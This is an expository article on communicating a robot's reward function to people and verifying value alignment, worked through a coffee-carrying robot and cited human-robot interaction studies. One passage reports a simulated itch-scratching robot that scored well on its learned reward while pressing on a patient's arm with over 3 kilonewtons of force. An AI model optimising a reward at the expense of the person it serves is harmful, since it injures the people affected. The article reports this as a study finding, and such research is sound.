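# Communicating a robot's objectives to human collaborators and checking that they agree

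## What a robot's objective is and what it means for it to agree with a person's

Most robots that work with people act on an objective, a rule that scores what happens. The robot's planner can then search for the behaviour with the highest expected total score. Engineers call the rule a reward function. Sometimes they write it by hand, and sometimes the robot estimates it from the people it works with. A delivery robot might gain points for each parcel it drops off and lose points for each collision and each minute on the road.

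Such a robot is helpful only to the extent that its reward function matches what the people around it want, and they cannot see that function by looking at the robot. Research on communicating robot objectives, a branch of human-robot interaction, therefore has two tasks. The first is to have the robot convey its objective in a form people can use, whether words, numbers or behaviour chosen to reveal it. The second is to give people a way to check that the objective is the one they intended, ideally before the robot does any damage.

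### The coffee robot

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the positions of the arm, the cup and everything else on the table), actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. A policy gives the robot's action in every state. A trajectory, written τ, is one sequence of states and actions, such as a single route across the table. Researchers mostly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is a measured aspect of behaviour and its weight says how much it counts:

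$$R(\tau) = w_1\phi_1(\tau) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\tau)$$

Each φ is the amount of one feature along the whole trajectory, and each w is that feature's weight. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) points out that a weighted sum can express complicated objectives, because each feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop. We can simplify the task by dividing the table into cells. The person wants the coffee to arrive quickly but stay away from the laptop, so each step carries a penalty of 1, and each cell beside the laptop adds a further penalty of 4.

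In situation 1, the arm can take a direct route of 6 steps, 2 of them in laptop cells, for a total of −6 − 8 = −14, or a detour of 10 steps with no laptop cells, for a total of −10. The detour has the higher total. In situation 2, the direct route has 8 steps, 1 of them in a laptop cell, for a total of −8 − 4 = −12, and the detour has 18 steps with no laptop cells, for a total of −18, so the direct route is better. A robot with exactly this person's reward therefore keeps clear of the laptop in situation 1 and carries coffee right past it in situation 2.

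### Why people do not simply write the objective down

Choosing even a few numbers for a reward function can be hard for experts. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 expert practitioners wrote reward functions for an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to stay fed for as long as possible and could eat only when it was not thirsty. Each expert chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was by itself, whereas a learning algorithm adds up reward over time. Someone who made that mistake with the coffee robot might award a point for every moment the cup stays upright, and the robot would then earn the most points by never arriving.

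Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same pattern in self-driving research. Eight sets of authors described their process, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum until the car behaved acceptably.

Language models now write reward code that often scores higher on benchmarks than hand-written code, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that a robot does what people intended. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that giving a model an extremely detailed description of the desired reward often produced a result no better aligned than giving it no description. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers systems in which a model writes a reward,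 trains a robot on it and revises the reward. One such simulated robot, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, not a definitive statement of it. The designer probably chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the settings they had in mind, which leaves open what they would want in other settings.

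### Inferring the objective from behaviour

Another response is to have the robot work the reward out from what people do. This is inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL: inferring a reward function from behaviour that presumably pursues it. An IRL algorithm needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward, which it then runs backwards. People make mistakes, so the usual model is that they are noisily rational, meaning that better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

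$$P(\tau \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R_w(\tau)\big)$$

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, their chance of picking it approaches 100%. In situation 1 the two routes differ by 4 points, so the person takes the detour about 98% of the time with β = 1 and about 73% of the time with β = 0.25.

The robot can also use this model to infer the penalty from the person's choices. If it starts out treating laptop penalties of 1, 3 and 4 as equally likely, assumes β = 1, and sees the person take the detour once in situation 1, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 6% for a penalty of 1, 44% for 3 and 50% for 4. This single demonstration nearly rules out a penalty of 1 but barely distinguishes 3 from 4. A demonstration in situation 2 would have barely changed the robot's initial probabilities, because all three penalties favour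 the direct route there by a wide margin. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes the general case, in which a demonstration narrows the possible weights to those that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice, and many different weights can remain.

More demonstrations help only if the person is careful about the feature in question. Merker and colleagues' demonstrator moves past the laptop at varying distances because keeping the cup upright takes most of their attention. From the routes alone, the robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was busy with the cup.

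*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a decent justification for the noisily rational model. It shows that the exponential formula is the distribution that assumes nothing about a person except that their choices are good enough on average. The model also has known faults. In an example from *LESS is More* (2020), someone chooses between two equally good routes, one on the left and one on the right, each with probability one half. Adding two more routes on the right that are nearly identical to the existing one lowers the model's probability of going left to a quarter, although the person faces essentially the same choice as before.

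The value of β also matters, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating it is particularly harmful. In the coffee robot example, suppose the person takes the direct route by mistake in situation 1. A robot that assumes β = 1 then puts 87% on a penalty of 1, while a robot that assumes β = 0.25 puts 49% on it and has a much smaller error to correct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference will need richer models of how people with limited time and attention choose.

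### Three objectives that can come apart

The intended objective is what the person wants the robot to pursue, whether or not they could write it down. The robot's objective is the reward function it actually optimises. A third, the perceived objective, is what the person believes the robot is optimising. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes the gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned, which is a difference between the robot's objective and the perceived one. The perceived objective matters because people use it to decide when to intervene, what to demonstrate next and whether to leave the robot alone.

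The most familiar failure is that the robot has learned the wrong objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts wrong objectives into three kinds, all of which can occur in the coffee table example. The robot may have the right features but the wrong weights, such as a laptop penalty of 1. It may measure the wrong thing, such as distance to the laptop's screen when the keyboard is in danger. Or it may apply the right measure too narrowly, counting laptop cells on only half the table.

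A person can also misunderstand a robot whose objective is already right. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, imagine a self-driving car that brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety far ahead of speed would expect this, but another might be frightened. Such a misunderstanding can lead someone to spoil a correct objective. In the coffee table example, someone who has watched only situation 2 may conclude that the robot ignores laptops and raise the laptop penalty from 4 to 12. The direct route then costs 20, so the robot starts making an 18-step detour that nobody wanted.

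Finally, the person may misunderstand the task. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) considers grid worlds in which notches make some goals reachable. A person who overlooks the notches heads for a different goal, and a standard IRL algorithm infers that they value that goal more. Similarly, a person who has not noticed a laptop under a pile of papers will demonstrate the direct route, and the robot will infer a low penalty. This person needs to be told about the laptop, since showing them the robot's reward function would not fix much.

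To teach a robot well, a person needs to know something about the robot. The standard formal account is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016), a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Ideally, the person picks actions that teach the robot about the reward. To do so, they have to keep track of what the robot has inferred so far. Sanneman and Shah (2021) observe in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that this may demand more memory and attention than people have. This is a reason to have the robot report its current estimate, as Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) do in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, using a game where a person supervises a team of scout robots.

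### Agreement as near-optimal behaviour

Checking agreement requires a definition of it. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. The coffee robot shows that a robot can agree with a person without having the same weights. The route totals below are for the person's penalty of 4 and for two robots with lower penalties.

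| Situation and route | Steps | Laptop cells | Penalty 4 (the person) | Penalty 3 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, direct | 6 | 2 | −14 | −12 | −8 |
| 1, detour | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2, direct | 8 | 1 | −12 | −11 | −9 |
| 2, detour | 18 | 0 | −18 | −18 | −18 |

The robot with a penalty of 3 makes the same choice as the person in both situations. The robot with a penalty of 1 goes past the laptop in situation 1, where the person would take the detour. Both penalties are wrong, but we can't tell just by comparing them with 4 which one will lead the robot to choose differently from the person in these situations.

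Even larger changes to the numbers can leave the best route unchanged. Doubling both penalties doubles every total, so the best route stays the best. Or suppose the cup starts six cells from its destination and an engineer, to speed up learning, adds a point for each cell of progress and subtracts one for each cell of retreat. Every route that arrives gains 6 points, so the totals in situation 1 become −8 and −4, and the gap between them is still 4. This second change is potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus equal to the change in some score attached to the states. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that neither change alters how a reward function ranks trajectories that start from the same place, so infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour.

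*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) notes that a person and a robot with matching rewards are guaranteed to be aligned when they choose from the same actions, but not when they do separate jobs within a shared task.

Brown and colleagues define agreement by behaviour instead. Let R be the person's reward function. Write V with superscript π for the total reward, measured by R, that a robot following policy π can expect from state s onward, and V with a star for the most that any policy could achieve from there. The policy is ε-value aligned if

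$$V^{*}_{R}(s) - V^{\pi}_{R}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The formula measures how much the person loses, judged by their own reward function, from letting the robot choose. The robot's reward function does not appear in it. With a penalty of 3, the loss is zero in both situations, which is exact alignment. With a penalty of 1, the loss is 4 in situation 1 and zero in situation 2, so the robot passes only if the person will tolerate a loss of 4, which is their penalty for one laptop cell. Good behaviour in situation 2 cannot make up for the loss in situation 1, because the condition has to hold in every state. Since ε is in the units of the person's reward, one has to know the scale of that reward to interpret a tolerance.

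A robot with a penalty of 2 scores both routes in situation 1 at −10, so the route the person prefers and the one the person dislikes are both optimal for it, and it may take either. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. For exact alignment, Brown and colleagues therefore require every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward to be optimal under the person's as well. In these two situations, any penalty strictly between 2 and 10 meets this requirement. With more weights, this range becomes a region with flat sides.

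Whether a robot meets the definition also depends on the environment. Suppose that on a longer table the direct route takes 8 steps with 4 laptop cells and the detour takes 22 steps. The person scores the direct route −24 and the detour −22, so they want the detour. The robot with a penalty of 3 scores them −20 and −22, so it goes direct, at a loss of 2 to the person. It is therefore not exactly aligned on this problem, although it was on the first two.

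Muslimani and colleagues object to defining alignment through optimal policies alone. Two reward functions can share a best route but rank the other routes quite differently. A robot that learns on the job, among people, spends much of its time on those other routes before it finds the best one, and the rankings shape much of what it does in that time.

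## Stating the objective in weights and words

When people can recognise the features in a reward function, the robot can describe its objective by stating the features and their weights. "I lose 1 point for every step and 4 for every cell beside a laptop" describes the coffee robot's reward completely. A person who hears this still has to add up the penalties on each route to predict which way the arm will go.

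A feature-space explanation states the features or weights. A policy-space explanation shows the behaviour that the reward leads to, such as the arm taking the detour in situation 1. Someone who knows the weights has to plan to predict the route, while someone who has seen the route has to infer the weights, with the same ambiguity that a robot faces in IRL. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found a similar division when testing ways to score agreement between people and agents. A factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together, gave one component for similarity of features and weights and another for similarity of policies. So a person may well know a robot's weights and still predict its behaviour badly.

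### One reward, stated three ways

Two penalties are easy to read out. If the coffee robot had six, including the same two for steps and laptop cells, it could list them all, give only the two largest, or sort them into broader groups and give each group's average.

| The robot loses points for | Full list | Two largest | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step with the cup tilted | 6 | 6 | Spills: 6 |
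| Each cell beside a person | 5 | 5 | People: 5 |
| Each cell beside the laptop | 4 | | Electronics: 3.5 |
| Each cell beside a phone | 3 | | Electronics: 3.5 |
| Each step | 1 | | Extra movement: 1 |
| Each step high above the table | 1 | | Extra movement: 1 |

The full list contains the whole reward, but people can still misread it. The weights depend on the units. If the engineers had counted half-steps, the step penalty would be 0.5 instead of 1, and the robot would behave the same way. Comparing 4 with 1 therefore means little to someone who doesn't know what one unit of each feature is. The labels can also misdescribe what the robot measures. A robot that tracks only the laptop's screen would still list the feature as "laptop".

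If the robot described only its two largest penalties, it would say something like "Above all, I keep the cup upright and stay away from people." This gives no reason to expect the detour in situation 1. Mentioning the laptop would explain the detour but make situation 2 more puzzling, because there the robot carries coffee right past the laptop. The step penalty, one of the smallest on the list, decides that case, because the detour's extra steps would add 10 points of penalty and avoiding the laptop would remove only 4. In situation 1, avoiding the laptop removes 8 points and the extra steps add only 4. Which feature matters more depends on the available routes, and a ranking by weight doesn't show this. The robot could rank features by how many points they contribute to the difference between routes, but it would then need a new ranking for each table.

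Merker and colleagues instead shortened a list of eight features by having a language model judge whether a typical person would consider each one necessary for carrying the coffee safely. The model screened out the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. This makes sense for their purpose, which was to decide what the robot should ask about, but it would be risky for choosing what the robot reports. If a learning error had given the robot a large penalty for going near forks, this filter would remove the item its user most needed to hear.

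The grouped version covers all six penalties in four items: "I avoid spills, people and electronics, in that order, and I try not to move more than I need to." It doesn't distinguish the laptop from the phone. If two routes are equally long, and one passes a single laptop cell while the other passes a single phone cell, the robot takes the route past the phone. A person who has heard only about electronics can't predict that.

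A group's name can also be too broad. Merker and colleagues listed "staying away from electronics" among the objectives they gave their participants, although the robot had a distance feature for only one electronic object, the laptop. A person who heard such a robot describe its objective in those words might expect it to stay away from a phone too, but its reward would have no term for phones.

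### How people did with each kind of explanation

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared many types of explanation in experiments with people, using reward functions with different numbers of features. When the reward had more features, participants understood it less well and had a higher mental workload, which is the share of a person's available mental capacity that a task takes up. Direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information was also associated with higher workload. After direct information, abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding best. When the reward was complex, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

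Part of the advantage of direct information may come from how researchers test understanding. Someone asked which of two features counts for more can answer from memory after seeing the list of weights, but has to infer the answer after watching the robot drive. People who do better on such questions won't necessarily be better at predicting what the robot will do next.

Sanneman's thesis adds two other sources of difficulty: how many tasks the person is doing when the explanation arrives, and how many agents share the work. Together, the experiments suggest a trade-off in which more direct and complete information about the reward comes with a higher workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but the results showed that the right one depends on the domain, context and user.

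Less intuitively, participants rated scenarios with more agents more positively. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones. In an office, this might favour one arm that only carries cups and another that only wipes the table over a single arm with a dozen penalties. The ratings were subjective, though, and people can like an arrangement without being able to predict what the robots will do.

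### Abstraction as compression

Researchers had made the abstractions in the 2022 comparison by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate them automatically with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing a description while keeping what it conveys about some quantity of interest. Let X be the thing to describe, such as a cell on the table, let Y be its reward, and let Z be the label that the explanation gives it. The method looks for the labels that maximise

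$$I(Y;Z) - \lambda\, I(X;Z)$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity conveys about another. The informativeness, I(Y;Z), is the number of bits the label conveys about the reward. The complexity, I(X;Z), is the number of bits it conveys about the cell itself. If a given cell always gets the same label, the complexity depends only on how often each label occurs. A single label for everything has a complexity of 0 bits, and four equally common labels have a complexity of 2 bits. The number λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized, so a higher λ produces fewer and broader groups. (Sanneman and colleagues call this number β, but the coffee example already uses β for how reliably a person chooses.) Giving two cells with the same reward the same label lowers the complexity and loses no information about the reward, so the method tends to group them.

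What a person can no longer recover from the labels is the distortion. Sanneman and colleagues define it as the mean squared error of the best guess at the reward, given only the label:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{y}(z_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

The best guess ŷ is the average reward of everything with that label.

Suppose the coffee table has four equally common kinds of cell. Clear cells have no extra penalty, while cells beside a phone, the laptop or a person have penalties of 3, 4 and 5. If the robot distinguishes only clear cells from the rest, the average penalty for those other cells is 4. The errors are 0 for clear cells, 1 for the phone, 0 for the laptop and 1 for the person, which gives a distortion of 2/4 = 0.5. The accompanying table shows the same calculation for other groupings.

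| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0 | 3.5 |
| Clear; phone, laptop and person | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Clear and phone; laptop and person | 1 | 1.25 |
| Clear and person; phone and laptop | 1 | 3.25 |
| Clear; phone and laptop; person | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| All separate | 2 | 0 |

Knowing that the robot keeps its distance from people and devices takes less than one bit and removes six sevenths of the distortion. Knowing only whether a cell is beside an electronic device takes more bits and barely reduces the distortion, because it doesn't distinguish people from empty table.

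The two groupings with a complexity of 1 bit also show why distortion is useful. Each kind of cell has its own penalty, so both groupings keep exactly 1 bit of information about the reward, and the formula gives them the same score. But one grouping puts a penalty of 5 together with no penalty, which is a much worse error than putting 5 together with 4. Sanneman and colleagues chose distortion as their measure because informativeness does not measure how bad an error is.

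Neither quantity depends on whether a group has a name. At 1.5 bits, the robot could group the laptop with the person instead of with the phone, and the distortion would still be 0.125. People already use the word "electronics", but they would have to memorise an odd category like "laptops and people".

Sanneman and colleagues tested the account in two online experiments. In one, participants looked for the most rewarding path across a five-by-five grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 1. In the other, they collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. Each experiment had one reward function that changed smoothly and one that changed abruptly. The explanations were heat maps that divided the squares or colours into one to eight regions.

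The researchers also generated some poor groupings to produce explanations that were equally complex but less accurate. For example, they divided a grid into vertical strips when its reward depended on the distance from one square. After each explanation, participants ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could find and answered the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The grid experiment had 51 participants and the colour experiment 47, and the analysis used 45 from each. The table gives the rank correlations, where −1 would mean that one quantity always falls as the other rises.

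| Reward function | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colour, jumping | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The link between distortion and the ranking score is strong in the grid, but it is partly nearly automatic, because a heat map that misstates the rewards will lead even an attentive reader to the wrong ranking. The link between complexity and workload is weaker. It was significant for only one of the four reward functions when each was analysed separately, but it was significant in both experiments when the analysis pooled the two reward functions and allowed for differences between participants. Sanneman and colleagues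 note that earlier studies of explanations in general disagree on whether they raise workload, lower it or make little difference.

Path scores did not reliably track distortion in the colour experiment, even in the pooled analysis. Some participants found the best path by luck. The layout may also have mattered, because the grid experiment showed the heat map on the same grid as the path, whereas participants in the colour experiment had to look up each colour and apply its value on a separate task grid. If layout is the reason, the coffee robot's user might do better with a projector that shades the table around the laptop than with a list of penalties, though the experiment did not test this directly.

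The method also requires the reward function it explains, and the exact algorithm slows down considerably as the number of grid squares grows.

### Robots that state plans and priorities

Much of what robots say to people concerns their plans. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a warehouse robot reads out its plan when an operator meets it in a corridor and asks what it is doing. The researchers varied the order in which the robot listed its actions, and participants guessed its goal, which was to pick up two objects and leave by a particular door. *CoRI* (2025) concerns robots that touch people. Its 16 participants experienced the system's own statements, a scripted line naming the body part the robot was moving towards, and silence. They answered separate questions about whether the robot had conveyed its overall intention, every notable aspect of its motion, and what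 the person should do.

A person can know all of this about one movement and still not know the reward behind it. If the coffee robot announces in situation 1 that it is taking the detour, the person knows what to expect on this trip but not on the next one, when the detour may be longer.

Merker and colleagues had a robot state only which feature of its objective it was uncertain about: "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." Twelve participants then guided a real arm by hand to teach it. In the comparison conditions, the arm first carried out the route it currently rated best, or participants received no information. After hearing the sentence, participants overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature it named, but after watching the route they often picked the wrong feature. The sentence always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens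 when a robot names the wrong one.

The sentence did not significantly reduce perceived workload, which averaged 25.6 with the sentence, 28.3 with the route and 28.1 with no information. This may be because participants had to push the same arm through the same motion in every condition. Five participants preferred the sentence, five the route and two no information. One who preferred the route liked being able to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of sentence before preference queries, so that people know which feature the questions are about.

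A robot that has learned its weights should also convey how sure it is of them. After its one demonstration, the coffee robot could barely tell a laptop penalty of 4 from one of 3, and reporting only "4" would hide that. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), a virtual learner began its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". The more evenly its belief was spread over the possibilities, the more likely it was to choose "I'm unsure if". Each statement covered only one part of the rule the person was teaching, to keep the inference manageable. All three versions of the learner used this wording, so comparing them does not show how much the wording helped.

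If the robot can state only one thing, it should choose something the person doesn't already assume. Someone who expects a coffee robot to keep the cup upright and stay away from people would learn more from hearing about the laptop than about those two penalties, even though they are the largest. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, tested a version of this idea with 101 participants, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. They took turns with a simulated second teacher whose teaching they couldn't see, so their picture of what the robot knew kept going out of date. In some blocks, the robot began each of the participant's rounds with a summary of its average belief. In others, it estimated the participant's outdated picture and began with the statement that would best correct it.

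The corrections led to slightly better final agreement with the true reward than the summaries did, by 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person difference, and slightly better agreement than no statement, by 0.30. On a second measure, which counted only the improvement during participants' own rounds, corrections did better than no statement but not significantly better than summaries. The results support choosing content according to what the listener is missing. The robot made its statements by showing two table settings and marking the one it preferred, so the results don't show how well the same content would work as a spoken sentence.

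### Which form to use

When the objective has few features and the person has time to pay attention, a full list of features and weights is the natural choice, and the 2022 comparison supports it. The list should include the units and at least one worked example of choosing between routes, because otherwise the listener has to work out which route the weights favor. These additions are inferred from the weaker path scores in the information bottleneck study, and none of these experiments tested them.

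The same comparison supports grouping features when there are many of them. There is no fixed number at which to switch, but the six in the coffee example are enough to make grouping worth considering. Sanneman and colleagues suggest choosing the groups by deciding how much workload is acceptable, finding the corresponding complexity, and minimising distortion at that complexity. One would then have to check that people have ordinary words for the resulting groups.

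The thesis experiments give a reason to keep explanations short for someone who is busy with other tasks, but they do not settle what to leave out. Two suggestions here are inferences. The robot could give the groups or a single relevant priority during the work and offer the full list beforehand or on request, and a person who only needs to stay out of the arm's way for the next ten seconds should hear its plan rather than its reward. When the robot needs more teaching, there is direct evidence for naming the feature it is unsure of, but that evidence comes from only 12 people.

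Someone checking the reward for mistakes needs the full list, even if reading it is tiring. Suppose a learning error has left the coffee robot with a penalty of 10 for each laptop cell and a bonus of 3 for each phone cell. The average penalty for electronics is still 3.5, so the wording of the grouped statement doesn't change, even though the robot now takes detours to carry coffee past people's phones.

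## Showing the objective through chosen examples of behaviour

A robot can also show people its objective through its behaviour. Someone who watches the coffee robot take the detour in situation 1 learns that it will take 4 extra steps to avoid 2 laptop cells, and can use this to predict its route on other tables. The person is doing IRL on the robot's demonstrations.

How much a person learns depends on what they see. Huang and colleagues point out that on an empty highway, a car keeps to its lane and the speed limit however it trades efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger could watch this for hours and still not know how the car behaves in traffic. Huang and colleagues therefore use machine teaching, which chooses examples using a model of how the learner learns. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* defines the problem for a software learner that does IRL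 as finding the demonstrations that take the least effort and still lead the learner to a reward with the same best policy as the true one. When the learner is a person, the teacher also has to guess how that person learns.

### Choosing situations that narrow down the weights

In the model, the viewer knows which features matter but not their weights, and starts with a probability P(w) for each candidate set of weights w. The robot always takes its best trajectory under its true weights, w*, so all it chooses is which situations to show. After the trajectories τ₁ to τₙ, the viewer's belief is

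$$P(w \mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\tau_i \mid w)$$

Here P(τ | w) is how likely the viewer would consider trajectory τ if the robot had weights w. In the simplest version, exact inference, this is 1 if τ is optimal under w and 0 otherwise, so each example either eliminates a candidate w or keeps it.

Suppose the coffee robot's viewer knows that each step costs 1 and thinks laptop penalties of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 12 are equally likely. The true penalty is 4. In situation 1 the robot takes the detour, which rules out 1, because a robot with that penalty would have taken the direct route. In situation 2 it takes the direct route, which rules out 12. Together the two situations leave 3, 4 and 6, so the viewer's belief in 4 rises from 20% to 33%.

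The robot picks situations greedily. It calculates how much each available situation would raise the viewer's belief in the true weights, shows the best one, and repeats until no situation would raise that belief further or it has shown ten. Under exact inference with equally likely candidates, greedy selection is close to the best possible, because an example eliminates the same candidates whenever it is shown, so showing it later never makes it more valuable.

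Two more tables give situations 3 and 4. Situation 3 is the longer table from earlier, where the direct route has 8 steps and 4 laptop cells and the detour has 22 steps. In situation 4, the direct route has 8 steps and 1 laptop cell, and the detour has 13 steps. The robot takes the detour in situation 3, which rules out penalties of 1 and 3, and the direct route in situation 4, which rules out 6 and 12. The greedy method would show these two situations and stop, because an exact viewer would then be certain that the penalty is 4.

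Few people would learn that much from two routes. To rule out a penalty of 6 in situation 4, a viewer has to notice that a robot with that penalty would score the direct route −14 and the detour −13. For each penalty, the table gives the points a robot would lose by taking the route the viewer saw.

| Situation and route shown | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 6 | Penalty 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
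| 1, detour | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, direct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, detour | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, direct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

A viewer using exact inference rules out a penalty as soon as one of its entries is above zero. In Huang and colleagues' deterministic approximate models, the viewer rules out a penalty only if its distance from what they saw is above some threshold. A viewer who overlooks losses of up to 1 point can't rule out a penalty of 6 from any of these tables. The robot would need to show a larger version of the same trade, such as 3 laptop cells against 15 extra steps, where its choice would lose 3 points if the penalty were 6.

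In the probabilistic models, the viewer multiplies the probability of a candidate at distance d by exp(−βd) and never eliminates any candidate. With β = 1, after situations 3 and 4 the viewer assigns a probability of 66% to a penalty of 4, 24% to 6, 9% to 3 and almost nothing to 1 and 12.

The table uses the reward distance, which models people who have trouble comparing totals. Combined with the probabilistic rule, it gives the same exponential form as the noisily rational model of human demonstrators. Huang and colleagues also tried a Euclidean distance to model people who confuse trajectories that look alike. It is the average gap between the robot's positions on the two trajectories at the same moments. Their strategy distance is zero for trajectories of the same general kind and infinite otherwise, so it models a viewer who treats all detours around the laptop as the same, however wide.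 An infinite distance eliminates a candidate under either rule, so the strategy distance gives the same model with both, and the three distances give five different models instead of six.

All of these models assume that the robot shows its true best route, but legible motion may depart from that route. Sanneman and Shah describe a legible trajectory, an idea from Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), as one that lets an observer confidently infer the robot's goal. If two people are waiting for coffee side by side, the robot's arm might swing wide to the left early on to show whose cup it is carrying. That makes the goal clear, but a viewer who took the swing for an optimal route could infer the wrong weights. People also change their behaviour when they want to be understood. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in a review of what cognitive science can offer robotics, describe an experiment in which some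 participants just crossed a grid and others also tried to show an observer what its colours were worth. An IRL algorithm estimated the rewards better from the second group's behaviour.

### What people learned from the driving examples

Huang and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with three lanes, one other car and 21,216 possible traffic situations. Three kinds of situation were informative, and in each the robot car had two strategies. When it had to merge, it could go ahead of the other car or behind it. When the other car was in front, it could stay behind or pass. When the other car was tailgating, it could change lanes or speed up.

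Participants watched the examples that one of the models had selected. Then, in each of six new situations, they picked which of four trajectories matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each answer's score was the confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong. The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the data from the 161 who could say at the end what the car's two possible goals had been.

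The exact model chose just one example, a situation in which a robot with any other candidate objective would have driven at least slightly differently. The best approximate model, which used the Euclidean distance and the deterministic rule, led to significantly better scores. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, even though they showed more examples.

Comparing chosen examples with those a passenger would come across anyway is a fairer test of teaching. A follow-up study therefore showed 28 people a sequence of eight random situations, picked from 1,000 random sequences for its middling informativeness. Examples chosen with the best approximate model scored higher than this sequence, but the difference was not significant.

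The number of examples participants saw was unrelated to their performance (r = 0.03). Performance depended on whether they had seen the strategy that a test question called for. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge ahead of another car tended to assume that it always merges ahead.

An exact viewer would not make this mistake, because after situation 1 they would still consider penalties of 3, 4, 6 and 12 possible, and three of these four lead to the direct route in situation 2. The people in the study were more like someone who sees one detour and concludes that the robot generally takes detours.

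To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the examples of the strategy being tested. If there were none, they counted the examples of the opposite strategy as a negative number. This count correlated strongly with scores (r = 0.83). They then changed the selection method to add examples of any strategies not yet shown once no further example would raise the viewer's belief by much. They tested this coverage rule on 53 new people in a final study.

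| Comparison of scores | p |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model against exact model | 0.025 |
| Best approximate model against random examples | 0.23 |
| Random examples with coverage against random examples | 0.159 |
| Best approximate model with coverage against random examples | 0.049 |

In each row, the first condition scored higher. The p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons, and none is below 0.0125, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction for four tests. The researchers also picked the best approximate model after seeing how all of them had done, which favours it in the first row. The studies give good reason to show both strategies, but weaker evidence that this model of the viewer is the right one. For the coffee robot, the advice is to show one table where it takes the detour and another where it goes past the laptop.

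### Starting from what the viewer expects

Lee, Admoni and Simmons developed a second line of work, mostly with small grid worlds. In one of them, a robot delivers a package and can cross mud or go around it. They describe what an example teaches as a constraint on the weights. If the robot takes trajectory τ* when it could have taken τ′, then

$$w^{\top}\big(\phi(\tau^{*}) - \phi(\tau')\big) \ge 0$$

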